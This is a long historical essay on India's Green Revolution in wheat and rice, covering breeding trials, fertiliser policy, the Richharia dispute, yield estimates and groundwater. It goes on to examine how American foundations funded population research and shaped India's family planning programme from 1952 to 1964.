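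In 1966 agronomists tested two Mexican dwarf wheats and C306, a tall Indian wheat, with up to 200 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare. C306 yielded only a little more at the higher doses, while the dwarfs' yields kept rising. Borlaug used the graph in letters, articles and talks for years. The results at low doses mattered more to most Indian farmers. In a 2019 commentary, reprinted by the magazine Janata Weekly in *Myths About the Green Revolution*, the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone writes that the dwarfs overtook the tall wheats at about 80 kilograms per hectare. Indian farmers then used less than a tenth of that on average.

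About 80 per cent of India's cultivated land depended on rain in the 1960s, as did roughly two-thirds of the wheat region. Even canals were unreliable, because many had been designed to save crops in a drought rather than deliver water on schedule. Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh were better off. The Wire's *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened*, a review of Prakash Kumar's 2025 history, lists what the colonial state had left there, including canals, research stations and a large class of farmers who owned their land. Wheat that needed water and fertiliser was bound to do best in such districts, no matter who had bred it.

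### Subramaniam's decision

The Planning Commission, which wrote India's five-year plans, had long resisted concentrating fertiliser on the best land. India had to import most of its fertiliser, which used up scarce foreign currency. In 1957 a government committee proposed concentrating it in the main food-growing areas, but the planners refused because this would favour some farmers over others. According to Stone, they also had a technical reason. India had plenty of manure and rural labour, and the planners cited research indicating that chemical fertiliser should only be used with bulky manure, which keeps the soil in good condition.

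Subramaniam, who became agriculture minister in 1964, wanted to concentrate water, fertiliser and advisers in the same few areas because he thought spreading them thinly had produced little. The failed monsoon of 1965 and a war with Pakistan that year made his case more urgent. The government introduced a guaranteed minimum price for wheat and set up a Food Corporation to buy and store grain. It imported 250 tons of Mexican wheat seed in 1965 and 18,000 tons in 1966, then the largest seed purchase ever made. In December 1965 it also agreed to import large quantities of fertiliser and to let foreign companies invest in fertiliser plants.

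The opposition continued. At a meeting of wheat researchers in 1965, a member of the Planning Commission asked why India should give heavy doses of fertiliser to Mexican wheats when some Indian varieties responded well to small ones. In February 1966 David Hopper, the Ford Foundation economist in New Delhi, warned Borlaug that the poor trial results had led the commission to question the whole policy. In parliament, communists and the left wing of the ruling Congress party accused the government of giving way to American pressure.

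They had some reason to. Since 1954 the United States had shipped surplus grain to India on easy terms under a law known as PL-480. President Lyndon Johnson replaced the usual multi-year contracts with short ones and threatened to withhold shipments unless India changed its farm policy. His adviser Robert Komer wrote to him in March 1966 that "holding back on PL-480 can force India into revolutionizing its agriculture". Komer wanted to keep up the pressure on India even after the food emergency.

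But Komer's memo is weak evidence that Washington originated the policy. The Indian Council of Agricultural Research had invited Borlaug in 1963, the Mexican wheats were already in Indian trials that year, and Subramaniam had set out his approach before the worst of the shortage. Indian leaders also had their own reasons to dislike food aid. ThePrint's *Hungry India, a nawabi US President, 'Mexican blood'* reports that Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri asked Indians to miss a meal every Monday, and that his successor, Indira Gandhi, said after a call with Johnson that she never wanted to beg for food again. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, describes the Green Revolution as an Indian effort to end dependence on American grain. American pressure probably made an existing plan harder to oppose, particularly the parts that needed foreign currency.

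### Wide adaptation, step by step

Borlaug's wheats were widely adapted in the sense that they could grow at many latitudes. He and his colleagues also claimed that the wheats would do well on dry and unfertilised land. Baranski, following the geographer B. H. Farmer, argues that people confused these two claims. A wheat that thrives from Mexico to Punjab may still fail in an unirrigated field near the station where it was tested.

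The second claim depended on how breeders chose their plants. Borlaug advised India in April 1964 to spend the next five to seven years mainly on wheat for irrigated land, and to breed for the heavy fertiliser use that he expected soon. The Indian Council of Agricultural Research adopted all his recommendations. In 1965 M. S. Swaminathan, then a geneticist at the research institute in Delhi, wrote that a variety bred on rich soil could also yield well on moderate soil, but that the reverse was impossible. Two of his colleagues, N. N. Roy and B. R. Murty, gave a reason for selecting on good land in 1967. On poor land, yields vary so much from patch to patch that a breeder can't easily tell whether a plant did well because of its genes or its soil. This is a real problem, but selecting only on good land favours plants with the traits that raise yields there, and the breeder will not notice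 the traits that help a plant through a drought.

From 1965 the All-India Coordinated Wheat Improvement Program, modelled on the maize project, divided the country into five zones, tested new wheats at many sites and approved those with high average yields. In an invented example, a trial has four irrigated sites and one dry one. Variety A yields 5 tonnes per hectare on irrigated land and 1 tonne on dry land, while variety B yields 3.5 and 2. A averages 4.2 tonnes and B 3.2, so A ranks higher, although a farmer with dry land would harvest twice as much with B.

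The trials also used far more fertiliser than ordinary farms did. When the Mexican wheats did badly in the early coordinated trials, a committee decided to test them separately with more fertiliser. In 1967 it set the dose for these trials at 135 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, the amount Borlaug recommended. Between 1965 and 1970 Indian cropland received an average of 3.7 to 8.2 kilograms per hectare a year, between a sixteenth and a thirty-sixth as much. The government was deliberately sending fertiliser to irrigated districts, so farmers there could come much closer to the trial dose. The results were useful to them but of very little use to dryland farmers.

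At a conference in 1973, Glenn Anderson, the Canadian who coordinated the wheat programme for the Rockefeller Foundation, accepted the economists' point that spreading fertiliser in small doses over a large area would have produced more grain. He had preferred big doses for their "psychological shock effect on the farmer", who might attribute a modest gain to the weather but not a harvest two or three times the usual size. Harwood had inferred this motive from the promoters' general outlook, and Anderson stated it himself.

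### Did the widely adapted wheats do well on dry land?

Baranski tested the claim with a method that the Australian breeder Keith Finlay and the statistician Graham Wilkinson published in 1963. It treats the average yield of all the varieties at a site as a measure of how good the site is, and then fits a straight line for each variety:

$$Y_{ij} = a_i + b_i E_j$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the yield of variety $i$ at site $j$, and $E_j$ is the average yield at that site. The slope $b_i$ measures how strongly the variety responds to better conditions. A slope of 1 is average. A variety with a lower slope has steadier yields across good and bad sites, and one with a higher slope is suited to good sites.

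She applied this to trials in north-west India in 1964–65 and 1965–66, comparing C306, a tall Indian wheat, with Lerma Rojo 64, a Mexican wheat that Borlaug praised for its wide adaptation "fertilized or unfertilized". On irrigated land C306 yielded 2.89 tonnes per hectare and Lerma Rojo 2.96. On rainfed land C306 averaged 2.36 tonnes and Lerma Rojo 2.11, with slopes of 0.91 and 1.07. So C306 was, if anything, more widely adapted. The evidence is modest because it comes from two seasons in one region, and chance alone could produce a rainfed gap that size about nine times in a hundred. Lerma Rojo might also have done better with more than 120 kilograms of nitrogen, the most used in the trials. Finlay had reached a similar view from Borlaug's own international trials, and told him in 1966 that Lerma Rojo was better suited to high-yielding places.

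Several Indian scientists said much the same from experience. In 1967 S. M. Gandhi, working in dry Rajasthan, reported that tall varieties had given the highest rainfed yields. That year Indian researchers dropped the Mexican wheats from trials in the southern peninsula because Indian wheats consistently did better. When a colleague objected that dwarf wheats would succeed there with proper agronomy, Y. M. Upadhyaya answered that "proper agronomy is not possible under farmers' conditions". In 1969 J. S. Kanwar, a soil scientist and deputy head of the research council, asked for a breeding programme for rainfed land and complained that some trials had not included a local variety for comparison. Even Ralph Cummings, who ran the Rockefeller programme in India, had wanted in 1965 to recommend the best Indian wheat alongside the Mexican ones.

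No one seems to have dismissed these critics, and the programme's own proceedings record their complaints. But they lost the argument over where the breeding effort should go. Baranski found that nearly all the advocates of wide adaptation were Rockefeller scientists or Indians working in the north-west, many of them at the Delhi institute, which gained authority over breeders in the states. If one variety could serve most of the country, there was little need for strong local programmes. The claim also reassured planners who worried about equality.

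The foundation found people in India who were already inclined towards its approach. Benjamin Peary Pal, head of the research council from 1965, had argued in 1953 that wheat was an unusually adaptable crop, and in 1959 he helped to release an "all purpose" variety resistant to rust, a fungal disease. Saha (2023), in *Left Behind by the Green Revolution*, a review of Baranski's later book, notes that the centralisation of Indian research had begun before Borlaug arrived. The foundation gave Indian researchers seed, fellowships and an international reputation, and Anderson helped to run the trials. Without it, India would probably still have had a central wheat programme, but with less emphasis on heavy fertiliser.

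Indian breeders selected two improved dwarf wheats, Kalyansona and Sonalika, from Borlaug's material, and the research council released them in 1967. Farmers across the north quickly adopted them on both rainfed and irrigated land, and the two varieties dominated for more than a decade. By 1975 the programme's coordinator, M. V. Rao, was calling it "a dangerous situation" that so much land depended on two varieties, because a new strain of disease could attack all of it at once. Two years later he reported that hot weather had hurt both varieties badly while local wheats had suffered least. C306 remained popular on dry land and was often among the best rainfed varieties in the trials until 1989.

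### Richharia and the rice seed

Critics of the Green Revolution often retell the story of R. H. Richharia, a dissenter over rice who directed the Central Rice Research Institute at Cuttack, in eastern India, from 1959. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines, with the American Robert Chandler as its head. Richharia's account of what followed comes from an interview that the campaigner Claude Alvares published in the Illustrated Weekly of India in March 1986, some twenty years after the events.

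Richharia did not oppose dwarf rice, and had himself found a dwarf called Taichung Native 1 among 67 varieties from Taiwan. He selected a few plants that he said resisted disease and yielded more than 9,000 pounds an acre, and showed them to Chandler. He said Pal later told him that IRRI was sending tonnes of the ordinary Taichung seed and that India had to accept it. Richharia protested that the bulk seed was mixed and prone to disease, unlike his selection. He also objected when Chandler left 311 varieties at Cuttack without a quarantine certificate. According to this account, Chandler then told Subramaniam that IRRI would not cooperate while Richharia remained director.

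In January 1966 the government gave Richharia three months' notice, ending on the day the Indian Council of Agricultural Research took over his institute. He sued in the Orissa High Court and won after more than three years. He took charge again only briefly, and the next morning found his room locked with his papers inside. From 1971 he built a new collection of local rice at Raipur, in central India, for the state government of Madhya Pradesh. IRRI and the research council both wanted samples, but he gave them only a few and held back the rest until he had studied them. According to him, the World Bank then offered the state 40 million rupees for rice research on condition that it close his institute as a duplicate, and the state closed it.

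The setting of this story is well documented. The foundations created IRRI, the research council absorbed India's central institutes in 1965 and 1966, and Taichung Native 1 and IRRI's IR8 spread in India. His warning about disease was also sound in part. Breeders still use Taichung Native 1 as the standard susceptible variety when they test others for resistance. But his theory that the imported seed carried tungro, a serious virus disease of rice, does not fit what plant pathologists know, since leafhoppers spread tungro from plant to plant. Susceptible varieties help an epidemic spread even if they did not bring the virus into the country.

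The only sources for the private conversations, the ultimatum and the condition attached to the World Bank money are Richharia and advocates who repeat his account. He claimed that he had to go so that Swaminathan could become head of the research council, but Pal already held that post and Swaminathan did not get it until 1972. He also described Chandler promoting IR8 on returning from an early visit to Cuttack, but IRRI did not release IR8 until 1966. Alvares, who interviewed him, was not neutral. In *The great gene robbery*, Alvares says that Swaminathan "defected" when he left the Indian government in 1982 to lead IRRI. The court victory would show that the government had treated Richharia unfairly, but not that a foundation had arranged that treatment.

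*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) reports that India's whole national programme made at most a few dozen rice crosses a year around 1960, while IRRI averaged more than 2,500 in its early years. A minister short of food had reason to prefer the larger operation. A collection that one man controls can also disappear if he falls ill or loses his post, which is a good reason to keep duplicates elsewhere. Richharia's case meets half of the test for an excluded approach, because his work at Cuttack and Raipur stopped. Settling the other half would require independent trials of his best varieties against IRRI's. Trial data give stronger support to Gandhi and Upadhyaya's complaint about wheat.

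### Yields and incomes

Countries that adopted the new seeds were changing in many other ways, so a simple before-and-after comparison proves little. Gollin and colleagues dated the release of modern varieties for each crop, with dwarf wheat and rice in the 1960s and improved cassava and sorghum later. Across 90 developing countries, they compared yields of crops that had new varieties with yields of crops that did not have them yet. The new varieties raised annual yield growth by up to 1.3 percentage points for some crops. Yields of the two groups had not been diverging before the release dates.

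The second step uses what each country grew before the 1960s. If, again with invented figures, new varieties raise wheat yields by 60 per cent and cassava yields by 10 per cent, a country that grew 70 per cent wheat and 30 per cent cassava should gain 45 per cent. One that grew 10 per cent wheat and 90 per cent cassava should gain only 15 per cent. Because the crop mix was fixed before the seeds existed, the economists could use these predicted gains to estimate the seeds' effect on incomes.

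"Two Blades of Grass" found that new varieties raised food crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have left income per head in the developing world 17 per cent lower in 2010, a loss of $1,273 per person, or $392 in today's least developed countries. The total loss would have been $83 trillion, far more than anyone spent on breeding. The delay would also have added 223 million people, because higher farm productivity reduced birth rates, whereas Malthusian planners had feared that more food would lead to more people. The new varieties also reduced the land under crops.

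These results are the best evidence that the breeding was worthwhile, but they have limits. The estimates are valid only if the release dates were unrelated to how fast particular countries were about to grow. Governments also gave wheat and rice extra fertiliser, water and price support once dwarf varieties were available, so the measured effect is partly due to that support. The estimates compare breeding with a ten-year delay in it, so they don't show what the same money would have achieved if more of it had gone to dryland crops from the start.

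### How much of India's growth came from the seeds?

Historians have disputed the gains in India more sharply. Stone relies mainly on Kapil Subramanian's 2015 dissertation, which compares the Green Revolution years with the period before the drought, instead of the usual comparison between the bumper harvest of 1968 and the drought years just before it. Wheat yields rose after 1967, but growth in rice production slowed from 3.5 to 1.9 per cent a year, and growth in all food grains slowed from 2.8 to 1.9 per cent. Stone's graph of food grain output from 1950 to 2000 is close to a straight line, with a dip for the drought and no jump afterwards.

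Subramanian gives most of the credit for the wheat boom to tube wells, which are narrow, drilled wells with pumps. A World Bank mission persuaded India in 1965 to back private wells, and by 1969, helped by loans, subsidies and new power lines, farmers had almost a quarter of a million of them. Whether farmers adopted the new seeds depended on whether they had a tube well. Rice output rose sharply in the mid-1970s, when the wells reached rice farms. Stone's blog post, reprinted as GMWatch's *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019), gives good prices and tube wells about as much credit for the 1968 harvest as it gives the seeds. The rain had also returned. Cotton, tea and jute broke records that year, and so did crops in China, which had planted none of the new wheat.

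Stone concludes that the seeds saved roughly zero lives. Indian officials called the reported famine of 1966–67 in the state of Bihar a sham, and later studies found little sign of extra deaths. But India was importing large amounts of American wheat at the time, so the absence of mass starvation doesn't show that it could have managed without growing more grain. Stone argues that cheap imports had held back Indian wheat growing in the first place. Both can be true, since imported grain can save lives in a bad year even if it discouraged farmers in earlier good years.

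The slowdown in percentage growth is also less striking than it looks, because a constant yearly increase in tonnes always produces falling percentages. A rise of 2.5 million tonnes a year is 5 per cent growth from a base of 50 million tonnes and 2.5 per cent from a base of 100 million. Stone's two findings are therefore largely the same one. The same yearly increase also became harder to sustain. Earlier growth had come partly from ploughing new land, but the sown area reached nearly 140 million hectares by the early 1970s and has hardly changed since. After that, more grain had to come from higher yields or a second crop in the same year, and fast-growing varieties with irrigation made both possible.

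Seeds, water, fertiliser and prices probably each did little without the others, so any attempt to give the seeds a separate percentage of the credit would fail. In another article, *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint*, published in The India Forum, Stone doubts that India grew any more food than it would have otherwise. His graph doesn't support going that far, because nobody knows how the line would have continued without dwarf wheat. But he is right that the popular story credits the seeds with far too much. Even the Rockefeller Foundation's own staff in India wrote in 1973, after the US aid agency had found no significant gain in cereals per person, that India had made "no real progress" in improving the balance between people and food during the decade of the Green Revolution.

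### Pulses, diets and groundwater

The growth of wheat set back other crops. Pulses, such as chickpeas and lentils, give poor Indians much of their protein and add nitrogen to the soil, which reduces the need for fertiliser. Their yields had been rising by 1.2 per cent a year but fell during the Green Revolution years. The coarse grains grown on dry land, mainly sorghum and millet, had no guaranteed buyers comparable to those for wheat, and breeders had little to offer their growers until later. A household that ate more wheat and fewer pulses could get as many calories as before but less protein. Bouton (2019), in *The Paradox of India's Green Revolution*, argues that the policies of the 1960s, including fertiliser subsidies that later governments left largely unchanged, made it harder to give all Indians an adequate diet. He thinks the policies achieved their aim of self-reliance in grain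 and not much more.

The evidence on who gained on the farm is more mixed. Early studies by the political scientist Francine Frankel and the economist Wolf Ladejinsky found a widening gap between large and small farmers. A development economist writing for the Institute of Development Studies in Britain had feared the same, but recalls that in 1967 junior office workers in Delhi kept rushing home to their villages because the new crops needed so many more workers. An anecdote from one city isn't conclusive, but studies of farm owners can miss the benefit of more paid work. The seeds also later reached many unirrigated areas.

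Tube wells also lower the water table when they take out more water each year than rain replaces, and neighbours must then drill deeper or go without. Farmers with cheap electricity had little reason to stop pumping, and rice, which is usually grown in standing water, spread into the dry north-west. Bhaskar Save, an organic farmer who wrote an open letter to Swaminathan in 2006, said that India was extracting more than 20 times as much groundwater a day as in 1950. He was a campaigner and gave no source for the figure, but extraction clearly rose. Gollin and colleagues' income figures include the grain grown with this water but don't subtract the groundwater used up.

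### An institute for the dry lands

The Rockefeller Foundation had worked on sorghum and millet in India since the 1950s, on a much smaller scale than on wheat. In 1968 Sterling Wortman, a senior agricultural officer at the foundation, wrote to Delhi proposing a larger effort. Two years later its scientists began to discuss a new international centre for crops that grow without irrigation. Clarence Gray, a specialist on its staff, argued in an internal report that the technologies of the 1960s "had little applicability and relevance" in rainfed uplands. The foundation had taken only a few years to accept much of what Gandhi and Kanwar had been saying at Indian wheat meetings.

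*US–India Entanglements and the Founding of ICRISAT in India* (2024) describes how the idea became the International Crops Research Institute for the Semi-Arid Tropics, or ICRISAT. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations called two preparatory meetings in 1970, and Pal attended. The plan then passed to a new international network of research centres funded by several governments and the World Bank. Ford signed the agreement with India on the network's behalf in March 1972, and the governing board held its first meeting in Hyderabad that July. Cummings became the first director general. The institute worked on sorghum, millet, chickpeas and pigeon peas, and added groundnuts in 1976.

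Indians had been pressing for such work too. The research council had set up national projects for millet in 1965, pulses in 1966 and sorghum in 1969, and the five-year plan that began in 1969 gave them definite funds. Members of parliament from dry regions wanted more. In 1972 a member from Karnataka repeatedly asked the agriculture minister whether the money was not "meager" when 70 to 80 per cent of farmland depended on rain. By his own later account, Swaminathan welcomed the idea when a Rockefeller agronomist raised it, and he suggested adding millet.

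Politics also helped. The United States had just cut off aid to India over the war that created Bangladesh, and anti-American feeling was strong, but India could easily accept an institute with an international label. Indira Gandhi laid its foundation stone in 1975. She conceded that the Green Revolution had increased inequality, and wanted to extend its "modern methods" to dry land. In 1979 her rival Charan Singh, a farmers' leader who was briefly prime minister, dedicated the finished campus and told the scientists to give priority to reducing inequality.

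ICRISAT corrected the choice of crops and regions more than the way research was done. The 2024 history describes it as a continuation of the Green Revolution, with the same American and Indian scientists applying the same faith in higher yields to new crops. Its work also started later. Foundations had funded wheat breeding for two decades when India imported the seed, while sorghum and pigeon peas got an international centre only in 1972. Gollin and colleagues found that improved sorghum arrived later than dwarf wheat and rice and raised yields by much less. Part of this gap in results comes from the delay and part from biology, since a breeder can do less for a crop that may get no rain for weeks.

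## Population research, 1952 to 1964: donors create a field and help start a national programme

### Why Rockefeller needed a new organisation

By the late 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation's health programmes had cut death rates, and critics complained that it cured people only to let them starve. Others said that its new crops would feed more people than the land could support for long. Both criticisms concerned population growth, but the foundation put little money into reducing birth rates, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Population Related Fields*. Birth control was controversial in the United States, and many foreign governments saw American plans to limit their populations as unsuitable or even imperialist. Agricultural work was far less controversial. The foundation's officers discussed food, health and population together under the heading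 of "human ecology", which drew attention away from family planning.

The Rockefeller family had been bolder, though in private. In 1924 John D. Rockefeller Jr. gave anonymously to Margaret Sanger's American Birth Control League on the advice of Raymond Fosdick, later president of the Rockefeller Foundation. His son, John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a foundation trustee, wanted to act openly. He pressed for a survey of the Far East, and in 1948 the foundation sent a team, which reported a need for fertility control as well as education and better farming. The foundation still would not pay for work meant to reduce births.

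In June 1952 Rockefeller held a conference at Williamsburg, Virginia, co-sponsored by the National Academy of Sciences. That November he founded the Population Council, which would pay for research on contraceptives and populations, train foreign students and advise governments. Its second president, Frederick Osborn, was also secretary of the American Eugenics Society, and the Council regularly gave the society grants during his term.

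Much of the Council's money came from Rockefeller himself. The Ford Foundation also began funding it in 1954, but had reason to be cautious because Henry Ford II, who chaired the car company, might have been sensitive to Catholic opinion. According to HistPhil (2016), the American foundations sent money through the Council so that they would not appear to be promoting birth control. By 1960 Ford and the Council were the two largest private organisations doing population work in India, but they were not fully independent of each other, because Ford supplied more than 40 per cent of the Council's budget between 1954 and 1968, by the Rockefeller Archive Center's account. The Rockefeller Foundation set up its own population programme only in 1963, after several of the Council's projects had succeeded.

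### Paying for demographers

Demography, the statistical study of populations, had depended on donors in the United States from the start. Edward Scripps, a newspaper owner who blamed overpopulation for the poverty he had seen in Asia, paid for the country's first population research centre in 1922. From 1928 the main sponsor was the Milbank Memorial Fund, a public health charity in New York. It paid for Princeton's Office of Population Research, which opened in 1936 and ran the first graduate programme in the subject. McDonald, in *The Development of Population Research Institutions in Asia*, concludes that philanthropists and advocates, not scientists, were the main forces behind the early institutions.

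The Council and Ford made the field much larger. Merchant (2021), in *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World*, reports that the Council gave fellowships to 69 students from 21 countries in its first five years. In the 1960s Ford paid for population centres at the universities of Pennsylvania, Michigan, Chicago and North Carolina, which were already strong in the relevant subjects. At times half of a centre's students came from abroad. Officially, they came to learn how to run censuses and register births, but their teachers also taught them to see their countries' difficulties as population problems that family planning could solve.

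The donors believed that heads of state would listen to their own scientists more readily than to Americans. Mercedes Concepcion, a Filipino statistician, studied demography at Chicago on a Council fellowship. In 1964 Ford established a Population Institute at the University of the Philippines and made her its director. Four years later President Ferdinand Marcos asked her to lead a committee on population. The committee recommended a government family planning service, which Marcos signed into law in 1971. Concepcion may well have come to favour such a service without the fellowship, but she would have had much less influence if the institute had not existed.

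French-speaking countries, by comparison, sent few students to the United States and generally stayed out of the Council's programmes. Their demographers usually trained in France, where the discipline favoured larger families, and most rejected American ideas about population and economic growth. Where demographers trained seems to have affected their conclusions, although the French had favoured large families long before Ford's centres existed.

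### The demographic transition

These students learned the theory of the demographic transition, a country's passage from high birth and death rates to low ones. The sociologist Warren Thompson had described the transition in 1929, and the theory had changed a good deal in the 1940s. Without migration, a population grows by the difference between its birth rate and its death rate. Suppose a farming country has 45 births and 45 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so its population stays level. If clean water and vaccines cut deaths to 20 while births stay at 45, the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year and doubles in about 28 years. If births later fall to 20 as well, growth stops.

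Demographers disagreed about what brings the birth rate down. At Princeton during the Second World War, Frank Notestein and Kingsley Davis argued that modernisation does. Large families are useful in a farming society but expensive in an industrial one, so people want fewer children once they live in towns, work for wages and have some other security for old age. Notestein and Davis thought that colonial rule had brought many countries enough public health to cut deaths, but had held back the industry that would have cut births. They recommended independence and development aid, and did not regard population growth in itself as the problem.

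By 1948 Notestein was arguing almost the reverse. He now thought that rapid population growth kept farming countries poor, so they could not wait for modernisation to reduce births. He wrote that the problem was "too urgent to permit us to await the results" of gradual urbanisation, and called for research into simpler contraceptives. The birth rate, previously seen as a result of development, was now something a government could lower to bring development about. The argument about empire disappeared, and Greenhalgh (1996) later complained that theories of fertility change ignored the unequal power between rich and poor countries, a subject that Notestein and Davis had raised in 1944.

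### Did the money change the theory?

Merchant makes the strongest case that funding influenced demographers' ideas. In 1944 the Rockefeller Foundation made its first grant to the Princeton office and immediately replaced Milbank as its largest patron. That summer two social scientists connected with the foundation told one of its officers by letter that they doubted independence and aid would lower birth rates. Notestein soon began to revise his theory, and Merchant thinks this was "likely in response", though she has no letter in which he says so. She also offers a subtler explanation than pressure. Notestein and Davis never stopped believing that development would slow population growth, but they realised that the philanthropists who could afford to promote it abroad didn't want to, so they turned to something that donors might support.

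Balasubramanian's dissertation on Cold War family planning, *Communicating Contraception* (2018), gives more weight to what Notestein saw in 1948, when he and his Princeton colleague Irene Taeuber joined the Far East survey and spent part of it in occupied Japan. They found that the birth rate was already low, although Japan had not industrialised as much as western Europe, and that farming communities wanted contraceptives. These findings were a respectable scientific reason to think that birth control could come before prosperity. But the Rockefeller Foundation had paid for the trip, and by Merchant's dates Notestein's views had begun to change before it.

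The foundation chose Princeton while Notestein was still arguing for independence and industry, so the shift is not explained by the foundation picking researchers who already held the new view. The foundation also avoided funding birth control for years afterwards, which suggests it was not simply paying for a case in its favour. Other pressures also encouraged the shift. The communist victory in China in 1949 made American officials anxious about poor Asian countries, and the State Department paid for Davis's study of India's population. The money probably made the new theory spread faster and further than the evidence alone would have.

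The effect of donor funding is easier to see in the ideas that donors did not take up. Taeuber argued that educating women would lower births more than supplying contraceptives would. According to Balasubramanian, Taeuber's proposal never gained institutional support, partly because established Princeton demographers dominated publication and outside funding. Dissenting scholars did not always lose their positions, though. Philip Hauser criticised his colleagues' work as social engineering and still directed Chicago's centre with Ford funding.

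### A study made to order

One piece of research can be traced to its funder much more directly. In 1954 Hugh Moore, who had made a fortune from the Dixie paper cup, posted a pamphlet called "The Population Bomb" to businessmen and diplomats. It warned that population growth abroad would lead to communism and nuclear war. The pamphlet persuaded Eugene Black, president of the World Bank, that loans to fast-growing countries would be wasted. It was plainly about American interests, so Black couldn't send it to those countries' leaders. He asked Notestein to write something more suitable. Notestein replied that he had no evidence that rapid population growth prevented development. The World Bank then gave Princeton a grant to look for that evidence.

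The resulting study of India, by the Princeton demographer Ansley Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover, was published in 1958. They could not wait decades for data, so they used a simulation. Coale projected India's population over thirty years at several birth rates, and Hoover calculated how the economy would grow in each case. They assumed that households with fewer children save more, and that these savings pay for investment. They also assumed that extra people raise national income by a smaller percentage than they raise the population. On these assumptions, income per head after thirty years was 40 per cent higher if the birth rate halved than if it stayed the same.

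Much of such a gain can come from dividing output among fewer people. Suppose the high-birth version of a country ends up with 125 people for every 100 in the low-birth version. If both produce the same total, the low-birth version is already 25 per cent richer per head, and needs only 12 per cent more output to be 40 per cent richer. The gap is smaller if one assumes that the extra 25 people would produce a good deal themselves.

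The study showed that lower birth rates could speed up growth, but not that higher ones would prevent it. Coale himself later cited it as evidence that high fertility was "an impediment if not a total barrier" to development. In 1963 the National Academy of Sciences published a report on world population that largely repeated the study's results. The Council had paid for the report, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky, who organised it, had decided in advance that it would call for American action. President John F. Kennedy then offered family planning help to any country that asked. In the late 1960s Latin American economists and demographers attacked the study, arguing that birth control was no substitute for changing the structure of an economy.

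### What India had already decided

India's population policy also had domestic origins. Under British rule, the princely state of Mysore opened the world's first government birth control clinics. The All India Women's Conference supported access to contraceptives, and before independence the economist Radhakamal Mukerjee led a working group of the Congress party's planning committee that recommended free contraception. Some of these supporters had ugly motives. The Book Review, discussing a history by Mytheli Sreenivas, notes that elite Indians worried early on about the birth rates of lower castes and Muslims.

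In 1952 India's first five-year plan made slower population growth a national goal, the first such policy in the world. The plan set aside 6.5 million rupees for it, about $1.4 million at the time. The health minister, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, favoured the rhythm method. She had been close to Gandhi, who opposed artificial contraception.

The India Forum's *Planning the Family, Planning the Nation* (2021) suggests that Ford's aid was conditional on India adopting a national population programme. The dates make this unlikely, since Ford's first direct grant for family planning came in 1959. Foreign donors had more influence on how the programme developed than on its adoption. In the mid-1950s Douglas Ensminger, the head of Ford's Delhi office, helped bring Notestein and New York's health commissioner to advise Kaur, who accepted their advice to spend more on training staff. Early results from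 Coale and Hoover's study reached the government in 1956, and the second five-year plan raised spending on family planning almost tenfold. Balasubramanian presents the increase as a response to the study. The planners were already moving in that direction, but a forecast with figures for India must have helped them against a reluctant health ministry.

The foundations also had little competition from other foreign donors. India had asked the United Nations and the World Health Organization to study methods of family planning, but American officials and their allies blocked such work. When a presidential committee proposed in 1959 that the United States government should help, Dwight Eisenhower refused and said private philanthropy should do it.

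### The Khanna study

The Rockefeller Foundation made one large exception to its caution in 1953, when it agreed to fund a study by the Harvard School of Public Health in Ludhiana district, Punjab, with headquarters in the market town of Khanna. The study was India's first major field trial of birth control and ran until 1960. Williams (2013), in a dissertation on the study, calls Khanna a site of experiment for both the Indian state and international organisations. Butler (1973), reviewing Mahmood Mamdani's later book on the study, *The Myth of Population Control*, put the cost at a million dollars, shared between the foundation and the Indian government.

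The epidemiologist John Gordon directed the study and designed it like a medical trial. Field staff gave contraceptives to a test population but not to a control population. Birth rates can change for many reasons, such as later marriage or a bad harvest, and the control group was meant to show how much they would have changed without the programme. Balasubramanian describes the contraceptives as spermicidal foam tablets, while The Tribune's *Mamdani's Punjab connection goes back to India's 1st birth control study* says they were pills. The trial failed, but according to LSHTM's *Producing a Population Laboratory* (2013), Khanna remained an important research site for decades.

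In 1970 Mamdani, then a young scholar, went to Manupur, one of the test villages, to find out why. His book, *The Myth of Population Control*, came out in 1972. Villagers told him they had given the interviewers false answers. Counterview (2025) adds that the research assistants knew this and fabricated data themselves. Mamdani's main argument was that most families in Manupur farmed with little machinery and relied on their children's labour, so they had good reason to want many children, and free contraceptives did nothing to change that. He thought the researchers had mistaken this sensible decision for ignorance.

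Notestein had once believed something similar. Between the wars, he had helped carry out research in the United States which suggested that people would not want smaller families until they had other sources of economic security.

Mamdani's evidence also has weaknesses. He worked mainly in one village, ten years after the trial ended, and people who had told Harvard's staff what they wanted to hear might have done the same with him. False answers about attitudes matter less in a trial that counts births, unless the staff made up births too. A defender of birth control could argue that foam tablets were awkward and unreliable, so the trial may have shown only that villagers disliked the method. The Population Council drew a similar lesson from older contraceptives in general, and it researched the intrauterine device (IUD) because it wanted a method that did not depend on the user's continued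 motivation. Others concluded that the villagers needed more persuasion. Counterview's claim that India launched its family planning programme because of the Khanna study must be wrong, because the policy came a year before the study began.

### Asking people what they wanted

The dispute over Khanna depended on whether poor people already wanted fewer children. Demographers investigated this with surveys of knowledge, attitudes and practice (KAP). Interviewers asked women which contraceptives they knew of, whether they approved of family planning, whether they wanted more children, and whether they were using contraception. By 1970 demographers had carried out about 400 of these surveys in at least fifty countries.

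Their sponsors were most interested in the gap between what women wanted and what they did. Suppose that 50 of 100 women say they want no more children, and 5 of those 50 use a contraceptive. The other 45 look like unmet demand, and a government could expect many of them to use a clinic if it opened one.

The calculation depends on taking the answers at face value. For one standard question, interviewers told a woman that some couples do something to avoid having too many children, and asked whether, generally speaking, she approved. She could say yes out of politeness, or because she had no objection to what other people did. Critics complained that foreign experts who did not speak the local language had written the questionnaires, and that poorly trained interviewers read them out too fast. Interviewers often explained what a question meant and steered women towards a usable answer. Some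 women refused to reply or made fun of the interviewer, but analysts lost these protests when they fitted the answers into standard categories. The surveys also reached mainly people who were easy to find, and many served as advertising for the IUD because they accompanied campaigns to promote it.

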